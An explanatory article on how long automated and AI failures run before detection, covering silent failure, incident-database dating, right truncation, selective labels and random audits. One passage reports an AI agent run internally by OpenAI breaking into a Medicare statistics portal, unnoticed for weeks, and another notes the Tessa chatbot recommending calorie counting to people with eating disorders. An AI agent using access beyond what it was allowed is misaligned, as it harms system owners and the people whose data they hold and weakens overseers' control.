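# Detection lag: why AI failures can run for months or years before anyone notices

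## What detection lag is and how it is divided into stages

Detection lag is the time between the first harm an automated system causes and the moment someone able to act recognizes the system as the cause. The system can be a statistical model that learned from data or a rule written by a programmer, and the lag can last minutes or years. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare debts many people did not owe, lasted years, as did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. American hospitals had long used the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool meant to warn doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers found that it performed far worse than its maker had reported.

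Long lags tend to go with silent failure, in which a system keeps producing normal-looking output and raises no alarm. A crashed website, by contrast, is obvious to everyone who tries to use it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with people who run machine learning systems. Their paper, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, starts from the observation that these systems fail by making wrong decisions rather than by crashing. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that deliver language models to customers, includes cases where a server drops part of a conversation or swaps in a cheaper model and still returns the status code for success.

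*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines silent failure formally. An operator takes a set of measurements of a running system, such as error counts, response times and quality scores, and each has a normal range when things go well. The variable δ is 1 if at least one measurement is outside its normal range, and 0 if none is. A failure is silent when the system is failing and δ = 0. As long as the set of measurements stays the same, the operator will never detect the failure with them, so the expected time to detection by these measurements is infinite. The failure is discovered only if someone adds a measurement or reads the outputs by hand, or if the harm grows until people elsewhere notice. Sometimes a suitable measurement existed but nobody had installed it. In harder cases, nothing the operator can observe in the running system would distinguish failure from normal operation.

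Bajaj classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning they came to light weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and one independent researcher compiled it from court papers, regulatory filings and published postmortems, so it doesn't show how common silent failures are in general. The true share could well be higher, because unflagged faults are rarely recorded.

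### Models, labels and rules

A prediction model is a formula, usually fitted by computer to past cases, that uses the facts of a new case to guess something not yet known. A bank's model might use an applicant's income and payment history to estimate the probability of default. The label is the true outcome, in this case whether the borrower defaulted, which the bank can later compare with the guess. The error rate is the share of guesses that turn out wrong, so calculating it requires labels. It can combine two kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed cases, which usually hurt different people.

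Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. If the bank built its model in good years and a recession follows, the applicants change but the formula does not, and more of its guesses may be wrong. Many shifts do no damage, however. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) treat telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels as an open problem. A change in the incoming data is therefore a reason to check the model's accuracy, but does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

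Several of the best-documented long failures involved no machine learning model. A rule such as "if declared income differs from the tax record by more than a set amount, send a demand" isn't learned from data, but software can still apply it to a million people. Such rules belong beside machine learning because both repeat one mistake for everybody in the same position, and in both cases the operator needs an independent source of truth to notice. Bajaj counts the British Post Office's Horizon system among AI failures. This stretches the term, since Horizon was accounting software, but it failed in a similar way. Auditors took its figures as the truth, and the false shortfalls it reported led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

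Anyone with access to a simple rule can read it, and a lawyer or an accountant may spot the fault before there are any outcomes to check, but a reader can learn very little from the fitted numbers inside a large model. So when a rule-based failure ran for years, the opacity of machine learning cannot be the explanation, and the cause must be how the organization listened or checked.

### The dates in a failure's life

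Eight dates mark the course of a failure, though few cases have a known date for each.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The operator starts using the system on real cases. |
| Onset | The system harms someone for the first time. |
| First signal | A complaint, test result, legal opinion or statistic points to the fault, whether or not anyone acts on it. |
| Recognition inside the organization | Someone there who is able to act understands that the system is at fault. |
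| Exposure | The failure becomes publicly known. |
| Official acknowledgement | The operator or a government admits the fault. |
| End of the harm | The system stops making the wrong decisions, because the operator has corrected it or switched it off. |
| Repair | The operator reverses past decisions and compensates the people they hurt. |

The order of the stages varies. A newspaper may expose a fault before the managers responsible understand it, and a legal opinion or a failed test can come before onset, or even before deployment.

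Onset is the date that people most often get wrong, usually by using the launch date instead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with company filings to the American securities regulator, sets strict rules for it. The start date is the earliest date of the harm itself, such as the first wrongful denial or the first crash. For a false face match that led police to the wrong person, it is the date of the arrest. The rules exclude the release of the system (unless harm is its only use), a flaw that nobody exploited, the first report and the filing of a lawsuit. Even with these rules, the records gave a start date for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, the study used the date under which a public incident database lists the case.

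That substitute can be days or months late, because databases typically file incidents by the date of the report, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Standard forms will not fill the gap soon. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a template for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Only one of the template's 29 items is a date, the "date of first known occurrence", and it is optional. A regulator could not work out from that field how long a failure had gone unnoticed. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), nobody has even settled when a single incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring fault is one incident or many.

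Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline of one case, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister said the same day that investigators would ask why the government's own systems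 had missed it.

The lag was up to 54 days if it ended when OpenAI recognized the problem, and 88 if it ended when Services Australia did. Either endpoint is defensible, since OpenAI could restrain its agent and Services Australia could close the hole. At least 29 days of the difference passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email, and better detection at OpenAI would not have shortened that delay.

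### Failing to see and failing to act

Between the onset of harm and the first signal, nothing points to the system as the cause. The remedies for this delay are technical and administrative: collecting the true outcomes, checking a random sample of decisions by hand, and monitoring the statistics. The delay between the first signal and the end of the harm is a failure to act on evidence that already exists, so more measurement does little to shorten it. Shortening it requires a person whose job is to read complaints as possible evidence, the authority to stop the system, and legal pressure when the operator is unwilling to stop it.

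Recognition falls inside that second gap. Detection lag therefore includes the whole period when nobody saw the failure, plus the period when a signal existed but nobody with authority understood it. It excludes any delay after recognition, because that delay is a decision to carry on.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) includes two cases near opposite extremes of how the lag divides between failing to see a problem and failing to act on it. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, released a chatbot called Tessa in February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight. An executive of the charity first accused her of lying, but two days after the post the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down. Nobody has dated the first harmful reply, so the failure to see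 could have lasted up to fifteen months, while the failure to act lasted only days. In Arkansas, most of the delay came from the failure to act. When the state introduced an algorithm that cut disabled people's hours of home care, they knew immediately that something was wrong, and one of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off. Abandoning the algorithm took three years and a court ruling, even though the state already had any warning that monitoring software could have provided.

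Failing to see a fault and failing to act on it are harder to separate in practice than in a table. If a clerk files a complaint as the customer's own mistake, the complaint still counts as a first signal because it pointed at the system. The time afterwards counts as a failure to act, although the clerk may not have noticed any fault. Detection also often depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They add that when some harms are spread thinly over many people, the operator may have no way to find out except from those affected.

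### Discovering that a system exists

People can attribute mistakes to a system only if they know the system exists. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, including both hand-coded rules and machine learning. Organizations had abandoned 24 of them. The researchers describe six phases that these campaigns tend to pass through, often out of order: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death", which covers what happens after the organization abandons the algorithm. In the discovery phase, the public learns either that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.

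Pittsburgh is an example of the first. In February 2017, the city began a trial of predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur, without telling anyone. Residents could learn of it only in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an evaluation, so for twenty months no one outside could have complained about any failures. In Jordan, the discovery was of harm. The government launched Takaful, a programme that used an algorithm to allocate cash aid, in May 2019, and Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in October 2021. By October 2022, after complaints that aid amounts were arbitrary and confusing, the agency in charge had stopped using the algorithm to set them, but it still used the algorithm to decide who qualified. Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2023, four years after the launch, and Takaful was still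 running when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

The distinction changes what a remedy has to do. A woman who doesn't know that software produced her refusal sees one bad decision by one office, and she will complain about her own case. Unlike statistical monitoring inside the agency, public notice that a system is in use gives her and others a reason to compare letters. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned sooner than those that organizations used on people who might not know of them. But they chose cases with extensive public documentation, so the comparison leaves out undiscovered systems, and the real difference may be larger.

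### What the delay costs

Suppose an agency's system makes 500 wrong decisions a week and nobody notices for three years. Over those 156 weeks, it makes 78,000 wrong decisions. If somebody had caught the fault after 13 weeks, the count would have stopped at 6,500. The total is the weekly number of errors times the number of weeks, so halving the lag prevents as many wrong decisions as halving the error rate.

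Counting only the people affected understates the damage when each wrong decision keeps doing harm until someone reverses it, as with a cancelled benefit. People affected in the first week wait 156 weeks and those affected in the last week wait almost no time, so the average wait is 78 weeks, or about 6.1 million person-weeks for 78,000 people. With *r* errors a week and a lag of *T* weeks, the total is *r* × *T*² / 2. Because it grows with the square of the lag, halving the lag cuts the total to a quarter, about 1.5 million person-weeks. These totals assume that the agency corrects every case on the day it finds the fault, but Johnson and colleagues found that in most of the cases where an organization abandoned an algorithm already in use, it left the old decisions standing.

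Evidence of a failure can be lost at many points. Often nobody records the outcome that would prove a decision wrong. Each case may look like bad luck, with the pattern visible only in the totals, and the operator may monitor speed and uptime but not accuracy. When people complain, staff may blame the user. The people harmed most may be unable to afford a lawyer, or may not know that software decided their case. Employees who notice the failure may keep quiet, and outsiders who suspect it may not have the access they need to test the system.

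## How long AI failures run and who finds them

Nobody has measured detection lag for AI failures in general. The nearest available figure is record lag, the time from onset to the date under which a public database lists the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median record lag of 117 days. About a quarter of their incidents had lags of 5 days or less, and another quarter had lags of 485 days (about sixteen months) or more, so the median is a poor guide to any single failure. The median also depends on how researchers determined when the harm began and which failures had come to light by the time they looked.

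### Dating a failure from documents

The evidence for how long a failure ran is usually a database entry and the news articles it links to. The easiest dates to find there are the system's launch, which companies tend to announce, and the articles' publication. Counting from the launch overstates the lag, because a system may run for years before it first harms someone. Articles appear only after somebody has noticed the failure, so counting from their publication makes the lag look too short, often close to zero.

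Suppose a benefits agency switches on an automated check in March 2021, and in May 2024 a newspaper reports that the check has wrongly cancelled payments "since at least November 2021". Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules set the start date at November 2021 and mark it "no later than", because the cancellations may have begun earlier. The lag is therefore at least 30 months. Counting from the launch would give 38 months, and counting from the article would give zero. If court papers later include a claimant's complaint from August 2021, that date replaces November 2021 and the lag rises to at least 33 months.

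When harm builds up gradually, as in a long series of chatbot conversations, the rules use the first harmful exchange with a date in the documents. For a fraud scheme that adopted AI halfway through, they use the first dated harm involving the AI. Language models did the coding and had to either quote the text supporting each date or answer "unknown".

Many documents give only a month or a year. The calculation then uses the first day of that period, which distorts the lag in the ways shown in the table.

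| What the documents say about the first harm | Date used | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| "On 4 May 2023" | 4 May 2023 | None |
| "In May 2023" | 1 May 2023 | Up to 30 days too long |
| "In 2023" | 1 January 2023 | Up to 364 days too long |
| "Since at least May 2023" | 1 May 2023 | Usually too short, by an unknown amount |
| After a launch in February 2023 and before a complaint in November 2023 | 1 January 2023 | At least a month too long |

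The last row starts the harm before the system existed because a harm that falls between two dated events is dated only to the precision the two dates share, which here is the year. None of this matters much for a comparison with annual and quarterly filings, but it matters a good deal when the aim is to measure the lag itself.

Using the database's date instead of the start date would have caused a larger error. The study examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it happened. When the researchers used the database date for every incident, 106 switched from "not warned" to "warned", because the companies had added the warning after the harm began but before that date.

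Official reporting forms could collect better dates. The European Commission's template for serious incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, so anyone with the completed forms could calculate the lag by subtracting the start date from the detection date. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission has not formally defined the three dates. An "end date" could be the day the operator fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, which can be far apart. They also describe how reporters could handle uncertainty by marking each date as known, estimated or unknown.

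### Why record lag is not detection lag

Allmendinger and colleagues merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents listed between January 2016 and September 2026. Editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which together supplied 2,872 incidents. The other 6,129 came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports into events. The researchers found a start date for 4,276 incidents, a little under half.

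The three databases date incidents differently. The AI Incident Database gives the date of the incident and the AIAAIC Repository gives a date of occurrence, while the OECD monitor uses the publication date of the news report. For the Medicare breach, using the news date would give a record lag of 97 days, and using the date of the break-in would give zero. Neither would show OpenAI's own detection lag of up to 54 days.

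Record lag overstates detection lag when the operator knew well before the press did, and understates it when an editor has worked out the true date and listed the incident under it. The lags missing for the 4,725 incidents with no known start date are probably longer than the measured ones, because a car crash has an obvious date but a scoring system that slowly disadvantages one group of applicants usually doesn't.

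*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measures a related quantity, the delay between an incident and the reports about it. For 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, the mean delay was 170 days. That is surprisingly long for events that bystanders can see, partly because a few extreme values can raise a mean. The paper fits the delays to a log-normal curve, which has many short values and a long tail, and the fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days. Follow-up stories may also inflate the mean, since the calculation subtracts the incident date from the report date and the 75 incidents had 565 reports. For deepfakes, whose makers usually want an audience, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

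The same calculation drops negative delays and delays of more than five years as invalid. Together these exclusions usually remove 8 to 13 percent of records. For car crashes, the five-year cut-off probably removes little except data errors. But it would also remove a welfare system that misjudged people for six years, which is the kind of case a study of detection lag needs.

### How much the databases miss

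California keeps a separate record of autonomous-vehicle collisions, which can be used to check the databases. Companies that test these vehicles on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database listed zero to four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The database listed none in 54 percent of those months, though the state recorded at least one collision in every month.

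The two counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If late reporting were the only problem, shifting the database series back by a few months should have made the two match. The best shift, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could easily be chance. After the American robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, press coverage pushed the database count up slightly while the company's reported collisions fell almost to zero.

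The comparison is not exact, since the database also covers other places and includes near misses. Even so, the mismatch is too large for delay to explain. Many collisions never become news, and lag can't be measured for an incident that never enters a database.

### Why recent failures look quick

A list of known failures leaves out those nobody has discovered yet, which are disproportionately the ones that take a long time to detect. Statisticians call this bias right truncation.

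A list of known failures can understate detection lag because it leaves out failures nobody has found yet. Suppose 100 failures begin every year, and half surface after a month and half after five years, so the average lag is about two and a half years. A researcher who lists every known failure that began in the last two years will find nearly 100 of the 200, all of them fast, and conclude that failures surface in a month. Looking back ten years reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The list would then include nearly all of the 500 fast failures but only 250 of the 500 slow ones, so slow failures would make up a third of the list instead of half.

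Disease reports also arrive late, and public health agencies correct for the delay by nowcasting. The method uses past reports to estimate *F*(*d*), the share of cases reported within *d* days, and divides each recent count by that share. If 40 percent of incidents usually reach the database within a month and last month's count is 8, the corrected estimate is 8 / 0.4 = 20. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies this kind of correction to the latest six months of autonomous-vehicle incidents and the latest four months of deepfakes, because 95 percent of the observed delays fell within those windows.

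The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *F*, which comes from incidents people have already reported. In the two-year list from the example, every known failure surfaced within a month, so *F* appears to reach 100 percent after a month, and nowcasting adds almost nothing even though half the failures are still hidden. The autonomous-vehicle data have a milder version of this problem. If only 5 percent of observed delays exceed six months, a six-month window is enough, but the log-normal curve fitted to the same data puts about 18 percent of delays beyond six months.

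A standard correction fixes part of this problem. A failure that began two years ago can appear on today's list only if its lag was under two years, so a researcher can divide the probability of each observed lag by the probability that a lag was short enough to be seen. The result is *f*(*t*) / *F*(*T*), where *f* describes how common each lag is, *t* is the observed lag and *T* is the time since the failure began. This recovers the correct proportions among lags shorter than the longest period of observation, but it cannot estimate how many failures take longer than that to be noticed. With ten years of records, the data would look the same whether 5 percent or 50 percent of failures stay hidden for more than a decade.

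The 117-day median very likely has the same bias. In the part of the sample that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, the number of incidents per quarter roughly doubled between 2021 and the first half of 2026, so many of the failures were too recent to have gone unnoticed for long. A fairer figure would use only incidents that began before, say, 2021, and the researchers have released the data needed to calculate it.

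### Who finds the failures

Companies rarely report their own AI failures to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the responsible company had reported the incident in its securities filings in 33 of 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent. The other filings either described the type of risk in general terms or did not mention it.

That percentage covers only failures disclosed in securities filings, so it doesn't measure how many failures companies detect. American securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading search result is unlikely to matter to someone deciding whether to buy shares in Alphabet. A company can also acknowledge a failure in a blog post, a letter to customers or a recall notice to a safety regulator, and none of these would count. Most importantly, a filing shows only whether the company told investors,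 and the company may have found the fault itself months earlier and kept quiet.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looks at a wider channel, public responses from the developer or operator of an AI system. Editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports containing such responses since 2023, and only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one. Incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system often drew few formal responses or none, so uncertainty about whom to ask doesn't fully explain the silence. This figure also measures acknowledgement, and it depends on the editors finding the response. The database relies on published news submitted by volunteers, and a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have each made hundreds of submissions.

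*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) comes closest of any study to showing who brings failures to light. It classified 202 privacy and ethics incidents by several features, including the source of the disclosure, and found too little reporting by both developers and users. But the source of a disclosure may not be the person who discovered the failure. A newspaper may disclose a fault that a claimant noticed two years earlier, and a count of disclosures would list only the newspaper. No published study appears to code discovery and disclosure separately across a large set of AI incidents.

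Company logs can be more direct, because an engineer or a monitor has to open each ticket. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analyzed Microsoft's log from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative-AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7 percent in the company's other cloud services. "People" here includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Part of the gap may reflect immaturity, since 45.9 percent of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Another reason is that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for conventional software, which track things like failed calls and slow responses. Reports of bad answers from a model often came from users.

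More sensitive alarms could raise these services' false-alarm rate, which was already 11.0 percent, against 3.8 percent elsewhere. Like every other list, the log contains only what somebody noticed. It includes outages, which are hard to miss, so the share found by people rather than by alarms could be higher among quiet failures.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Economists who study corporate fraud have worked on both questions for longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part, while parties with a formal duty to watch, such as auditors and the securities regulator, did not dominate. The researchers established this by identifying, case by case, who first exposed each fraud. AI incident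 records would need the same case-by-case work to show who finds AI failures.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old books closely, and the press and regulators were watching too. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra scrutiny would explain any higher rate of exposed fraud among them.

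Suppose that close scrutiny exposes fraud at 20 of every 1,000 of an auditor's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 8 of every 1,000 other companies. If the close scrutiny caught everything, ordinary scrutiny catches 8 / 20, or 40 percent, of fraud and misses the other 60 percent. If the close scrutiny also missed some fraud, ordinary scrutiny catches less than 40 percent. The weak point is the assumption that the two groups were equally honest, because an auditor that tolerated fraud might have attracted clients who wanted to commit it.

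AI has had no comparable event. To use one, researchers would need a list of systems in use, so that they could calculate a failure rate instead of a count. They would also need a group of systems examined closely for reasons unrelated to suspected faults, because an audit prompted by complaints would find more failures than usual and make ordinary detection look worse than it is. California's collision reports come closest, with compulsory reporting and a record of miles driven, but they cover only self-driving cars in one state.

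The overlap between AI incident databases could be used to estimate the total number of incidents, but the estimate would be too low because the databases draw largely on the same press. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. If two databases each held 100 incidents and shared 50, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. This calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but an incident that no journalist covered has almost no chance of entering any of the AI databases.

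A random audit would avoid most of these problems. Suppose a government examined 200 automated systems chosen at random from a complete register and found serious faults in 30. If the public record already listed 6 of those 30, ordinary detection would have caught at most 20 percent of the faulty systems, since the auditors would have missed some faults too. The auditors could also date the first harm in each of the 30 and measure how long the faults in the 24 unlisted systems had gone unnoticed.

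## Decisions whose errors produce no record

Some wrong decisions prevent the event that would have proved them wrong, so an auditor may find no trace of the error in a faulty system's records. When a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, its records show only the refusal, just as they would if the applicant would have defaulted.

In the selective labels problem, a system's own decision determines whether anyone observes the true outcome. For example, a bank lends to applicants its model scores above a cut-off and refuses the rest. It then uses the borrowers' repayment records to test the model and build the next one. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that the model rated the accepted applicants least risky, so a test on them alone overstates how well the model would do on everyone who applies.

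| Setting | Decision that reveals the outcome | Decision that hides it | Error that leaves no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Grant the loan | Refuse it | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Bail | Release the defendant before trial | Detain the defendant | Jailing someone who would have come to court |
| Benefit fraud | Investigate the claimant | Leave the claim alone | Missing an overpayment |
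| Diagnosis | Order a definitive test | Send the patient home | Missing a disease, unless the patient comes back |

Medical statisticians have long called this problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, cites a 1983 paper on how estimates of a test's accuracy can go wrong when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing.

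The missing records also push the operator towards stricter decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. Where the model was stricter than the officers, he could check its decisions, because the officers had made the loans and the company knew whether the borrowers had repaid. Where the model would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. The lender could therefore see the bad loans that cost it money, but not the wrongful refusals, which mostly hurt applicants. A manager who studies such records will find more reasons to tighten the cut-off than to loosen it, so a model that wrongly refuses a whole group of people can run for years without any of the lender's figures getting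 worse.

### What the visible cases can prove

Write *D* = 1 for a decision that reveals the outcome *Y*, and *D* = 0 for one that hides it. The operator observes *Y* only when *D* = 1. The error rate over everybody is

error = P(*D* = 1) × *e*₁ + P(*D* = 0) × *e*₀

where *e*₁ is the error rate among the visible cases and *e*₀ the rate among the hidden ones. The operator can measure *e*₁, but *e*₀ could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If a bank accepts 60 percent of applicants and 5 percent of those default, its overall error rate lies between 3 percent, if every refusal was right, and 43 percent, if every refusal was wrong. Ten more years of the same lending would make the 5 percent more precise and leave the range about as wide as before.

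The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and technical documentation. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong, and that the documentation may leave out the cases that matter most. A company could complete the documentation honestly and still not know how many people it wrongly turns away.

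### A fraud model with a good hit rate

Suppose a welfare agency pays 100,000 people and uses a model to choose whom to investigate, as several agencies in Europe have done. The model flags 1,000 claimants, and investigators find that 300 of them were overpaid, a hit rate of 30 percent. But the model's value depends on how many of the 99,000 people it did not flag were also overpaid. The investigation files don't cover those people, so based on the files alone, the total number of overpaid claimants could be anything from 300 to 99,300.

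The agency now investigates 500 unflagged claimants at random and finds that 140 of them, or 28 percent, had been overpaid. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen claimants would include about 280 who had been overpaid, roughly 20 fewer than the model flagged. Even that difference may be due to chance, since a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. About 27,700 of the unflagged claimants were overpaid, so the model flagged only about 1 percent of all overpaid claimants. Overpayment on that scale also suggests that the agency is miscalculating payments and that looking for dishonest individuals is the wrong response.

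If the random check had found overpayments in 1 percent of the cases it sampled instead of 28, a model with the same hit rate would have been very good, doing thirty times better than chance and catching nearly a quarter of all overpayments. The 1,000 investigation files could be identical in both cases, so without the random check nobody would know how good the model was.

The comparison is fair only if investigators treat both groups alike. An investigator who knows the computer flagged a claimant may look harder and count smaller discrepancies, so the agency should mix the two lists and not tell investigators which list each name came from.

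### Working with the outcomes that exist

The cheapest response is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes are known. If 90 percent of accepted applicants with a certain income and payment history repaid, the lender assumes that refused applicants with the same income and history would have repaid at the same rate. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) sets out the two assumptions behind this method. The first is that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. A strict cut-off violates the second assumption because it accepts nobody below the line. People violate the first when they act on something outside the records. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff turning down applicants over a court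 judgment that the model does not include.

Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach for predictions of neurological recovery, separating patients with known outcomes from those for whom clinicians could only estimate what would have happened. These estimates are better than having no data, but an expert with the same blind spot as the original decision-maker will repeat the error.

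Analysts can avoid some of this guessing by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposed a method for this called contraction. For example, two judges might each hear 100 randomly assigned defendants, with the lenient judge releasing 90 and the strict one releasing 80. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and has the model remove the ten it rates riskiest. If 8 of the remaining 80 missed their court date, against 12 of the strict judge's 80, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, and it works even if the judges noticed things that the records leave out.

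Contraction works only if judges have comparable caseloads and differ in leniency. It can test a model only at release rates up to that of the most lenient judge, so it cannot show whether the ten people whom even that judge detained should have gone free. If a court replaced all its judges with one model, there would be no differences in leniency to compare, and the method would stop working when people most needed it.

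*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used differences in leniency between judges to study records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases went to whichever judge was working at the time, which the researchers argue was as good as random. They reasoned that a stricter judge who ranked risk correctly would jail everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all their additional detainees among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and cut failures to appear in court by 18.7 percent. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut with an increase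 of 6.3 points.

Those results concern people whom lenient judges released, so their outcomes are known. The study's headline estimate, that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people, needs more assumptions because it involves releasing defendants whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to use the records of similar people to estimate what those defendants would have done. They got broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about hidden factors, which supports the estimate, but it is still an extrapolation.

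An analyst can calculate the best and worst cases without making assumptions. In D'Amour's lending example, the uncertainty comes from applicants the officers refused but the model would accept. In each of these cases, either the officers or the model is wrong. If such applicants make up 20 percent of the total and both kinds of mistake count equally, the gap between the two error rates could lie anywhere within a range 40 percentage points wide. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges by limiting how far hidden cases may differ from visible ones with the same recorded facts, but someone has to choose that limit, and it cannot be checked against the data.

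Wide bounds are sometimes enough to show that a better system exists. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues derive a test of whether an algorithm has a better alternative for every possible set of missing outcomes. If it does, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups of people and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they are still developing the software and real applications.

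Where people make the final decision, researchers can randomize the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a computed risk assessment in a random selection of bail hearings. Because the selection was random, hearings with and without the assessment had about the same share of defendants who would offend if released without cash bail. If the judge released two fewer such defendants per hundred hearings with the assessment, the judge must have demanded bail from two more. The researchers could therefore calculate how much the assessment changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate with or without it. In interim data from about 1,900 hearings, the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following it automatically would have produced worse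 decisions than the judge's, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would not have offended. The design assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told them about it and they changed their behaviour.

### Random audits and the people they burden

A random audit avoids the need for most of these assumptions. The operator picks some of the hidden cases at random and finds out the truth about them. In lending, that means granting some loans without regard to the score. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample, which is rare, from a lender of small loans. They used it to show that testing corrections for selective labels on accepted loans, as most studies do, gives misleading results.

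The size of the sample depends on what the operator wants to learn. If a share *p* of cases is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people still understand research that AI produces, calculates that 17 audits give a 99 percent chance when a quarter of cases are faulty. At a fault rate of 1 percent, the same formula gives 459 audits for the same chance. It is harder to measure the fault rate than to find one fault, and even the 500 checks in the fraud example left a wide margin of error.

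An insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud will never record a new type of fraud that scores low. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposes drawing claims at random in proportion to their scores instead. A claim scored at 20 percent is then ten times as likely to be investigated as one scored at 2 percent, but the lower-scoring claim still has a chance. In the paper's simulations, always choosing the highest-scoring claims could lead to a wrong model, while the weighted random draw appeared to find the right one. The paper conjectures conditions under which this holds in general but does not prove them. To estimate the overall fraud rate from such a sample, the insurer must weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

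Random audits burden innocent people. In the fraud example, the agency would investigate 360 correctly paid claimants whom it had no reason to suspect. An investigation that involves a suspended payment or a home visit harms them, and some people will find even a letter frightening.

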